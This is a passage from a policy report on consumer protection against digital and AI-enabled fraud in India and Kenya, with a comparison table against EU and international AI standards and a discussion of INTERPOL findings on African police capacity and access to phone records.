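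The UN safeguards for digital public infrastructure fit Aadhaar's problems most closely. Their principles include leaving nobody out, protecting data from the design stage and giving people an effective remedy when something goes wrong. A government that followed them would have to ask how many people fingerprint checks turn away, a question India's electronics ministry did not answer in August 2025. But no regulator enforces the safeguards, and a government can endorse them without publishing that number.

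### Shared losses, language and people without smartphones

The table compares local rules with imported ones on four practical points.

| | EU AI Act, NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss involving both a bank and a phone company | No rule on who pays | From 2027 the bank refunds losses that another firm caused, if the customer reports in time | Customer generally bears it; compensation guidelines promised |
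| Local languages | No duty to handle complaints in them | Complaint channels in several languages, voluntary | No specific duty in the AI strategy or cybercrime law |
| People without smartphones | Marks on AI content need software to read them | Text alerts required for larger payments | Phishing offence now covers ordinary calls |
| Complaints about automated decisions | Rights under the AI Act cover mainly high-risk uses | Voluntary under the AI guidelines; complaints to the bank under the rules on holds | Company must reconsider decisions made by software alone |

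India has done the most to address losses that involve more than one company, but through banking rules rather than AI policy. Kenya could address them in its compensation guidelines. Kenya's central bank and telecoms regulator already sit on the cybercrime committee, though the committee works mainly on national security and its members report to the interior minister.

People without smartphones remain the least protected, since they cannot use a complaint form in an app. None of the AI policies requires a provider to accept complaints through an agent or a free phone line. A payments regulator could require this without an AI law.

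### Police forces without the tools

INTERPOL's 2026 survey gives an idea of how far African police could enforce such laws. It reports that 94 per cent of agencies had too few digital forensics tools and that 8 per cent of intelligence analysts had advanced AI skills. Only 17 per cent of countries had cybercrime units with more than 100 staff, and many units had fewer than ten. These percentages match 34, three and six of the 36 countries that replied, so the figure for AI skills probably means that three countries rated their analysts as advanced, not that 8 per cent of all analysts have the skills.

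According to INTERPOL, 83 per cent of the countries that responded to its survey had a dedicated cybercrime law, and 17 African countries passed or amended one in 2025. Nearly a third of respondents still called for urgent reform, particularly on digital evidence, access to data abroad and AI-assisted fraud, so better laws would help some investigations.

Longer sentences would probably deter theft less than catching more thieves would. Suppose, for illustration, that one theft in 1,000 leads to a three-year prison sentence. The average punishment is then about one day per theft, and doubling the sentence would raise it to about two days. Imprisoning the thief for three years in one case out of 100 instead would raise it to 11 days. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

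Phone companies hold much of the evidence that police need. INTERPOL reports that operators often refuse to share records of SIM swaps without a court order, which can take weeks. Requiring an order protects honest customers from officials who want to track them, so police should not have free access to the records. Kenya's Act offers a better route by letting investigators ask a court for quick preservation of phone and internet traffic records. An operator could then save the records of a suspicious SIM swap on the day of the complaint and hand them over once a judge approves. The prosecutors' guide includes a sample application, which could help an officer who has never made one.
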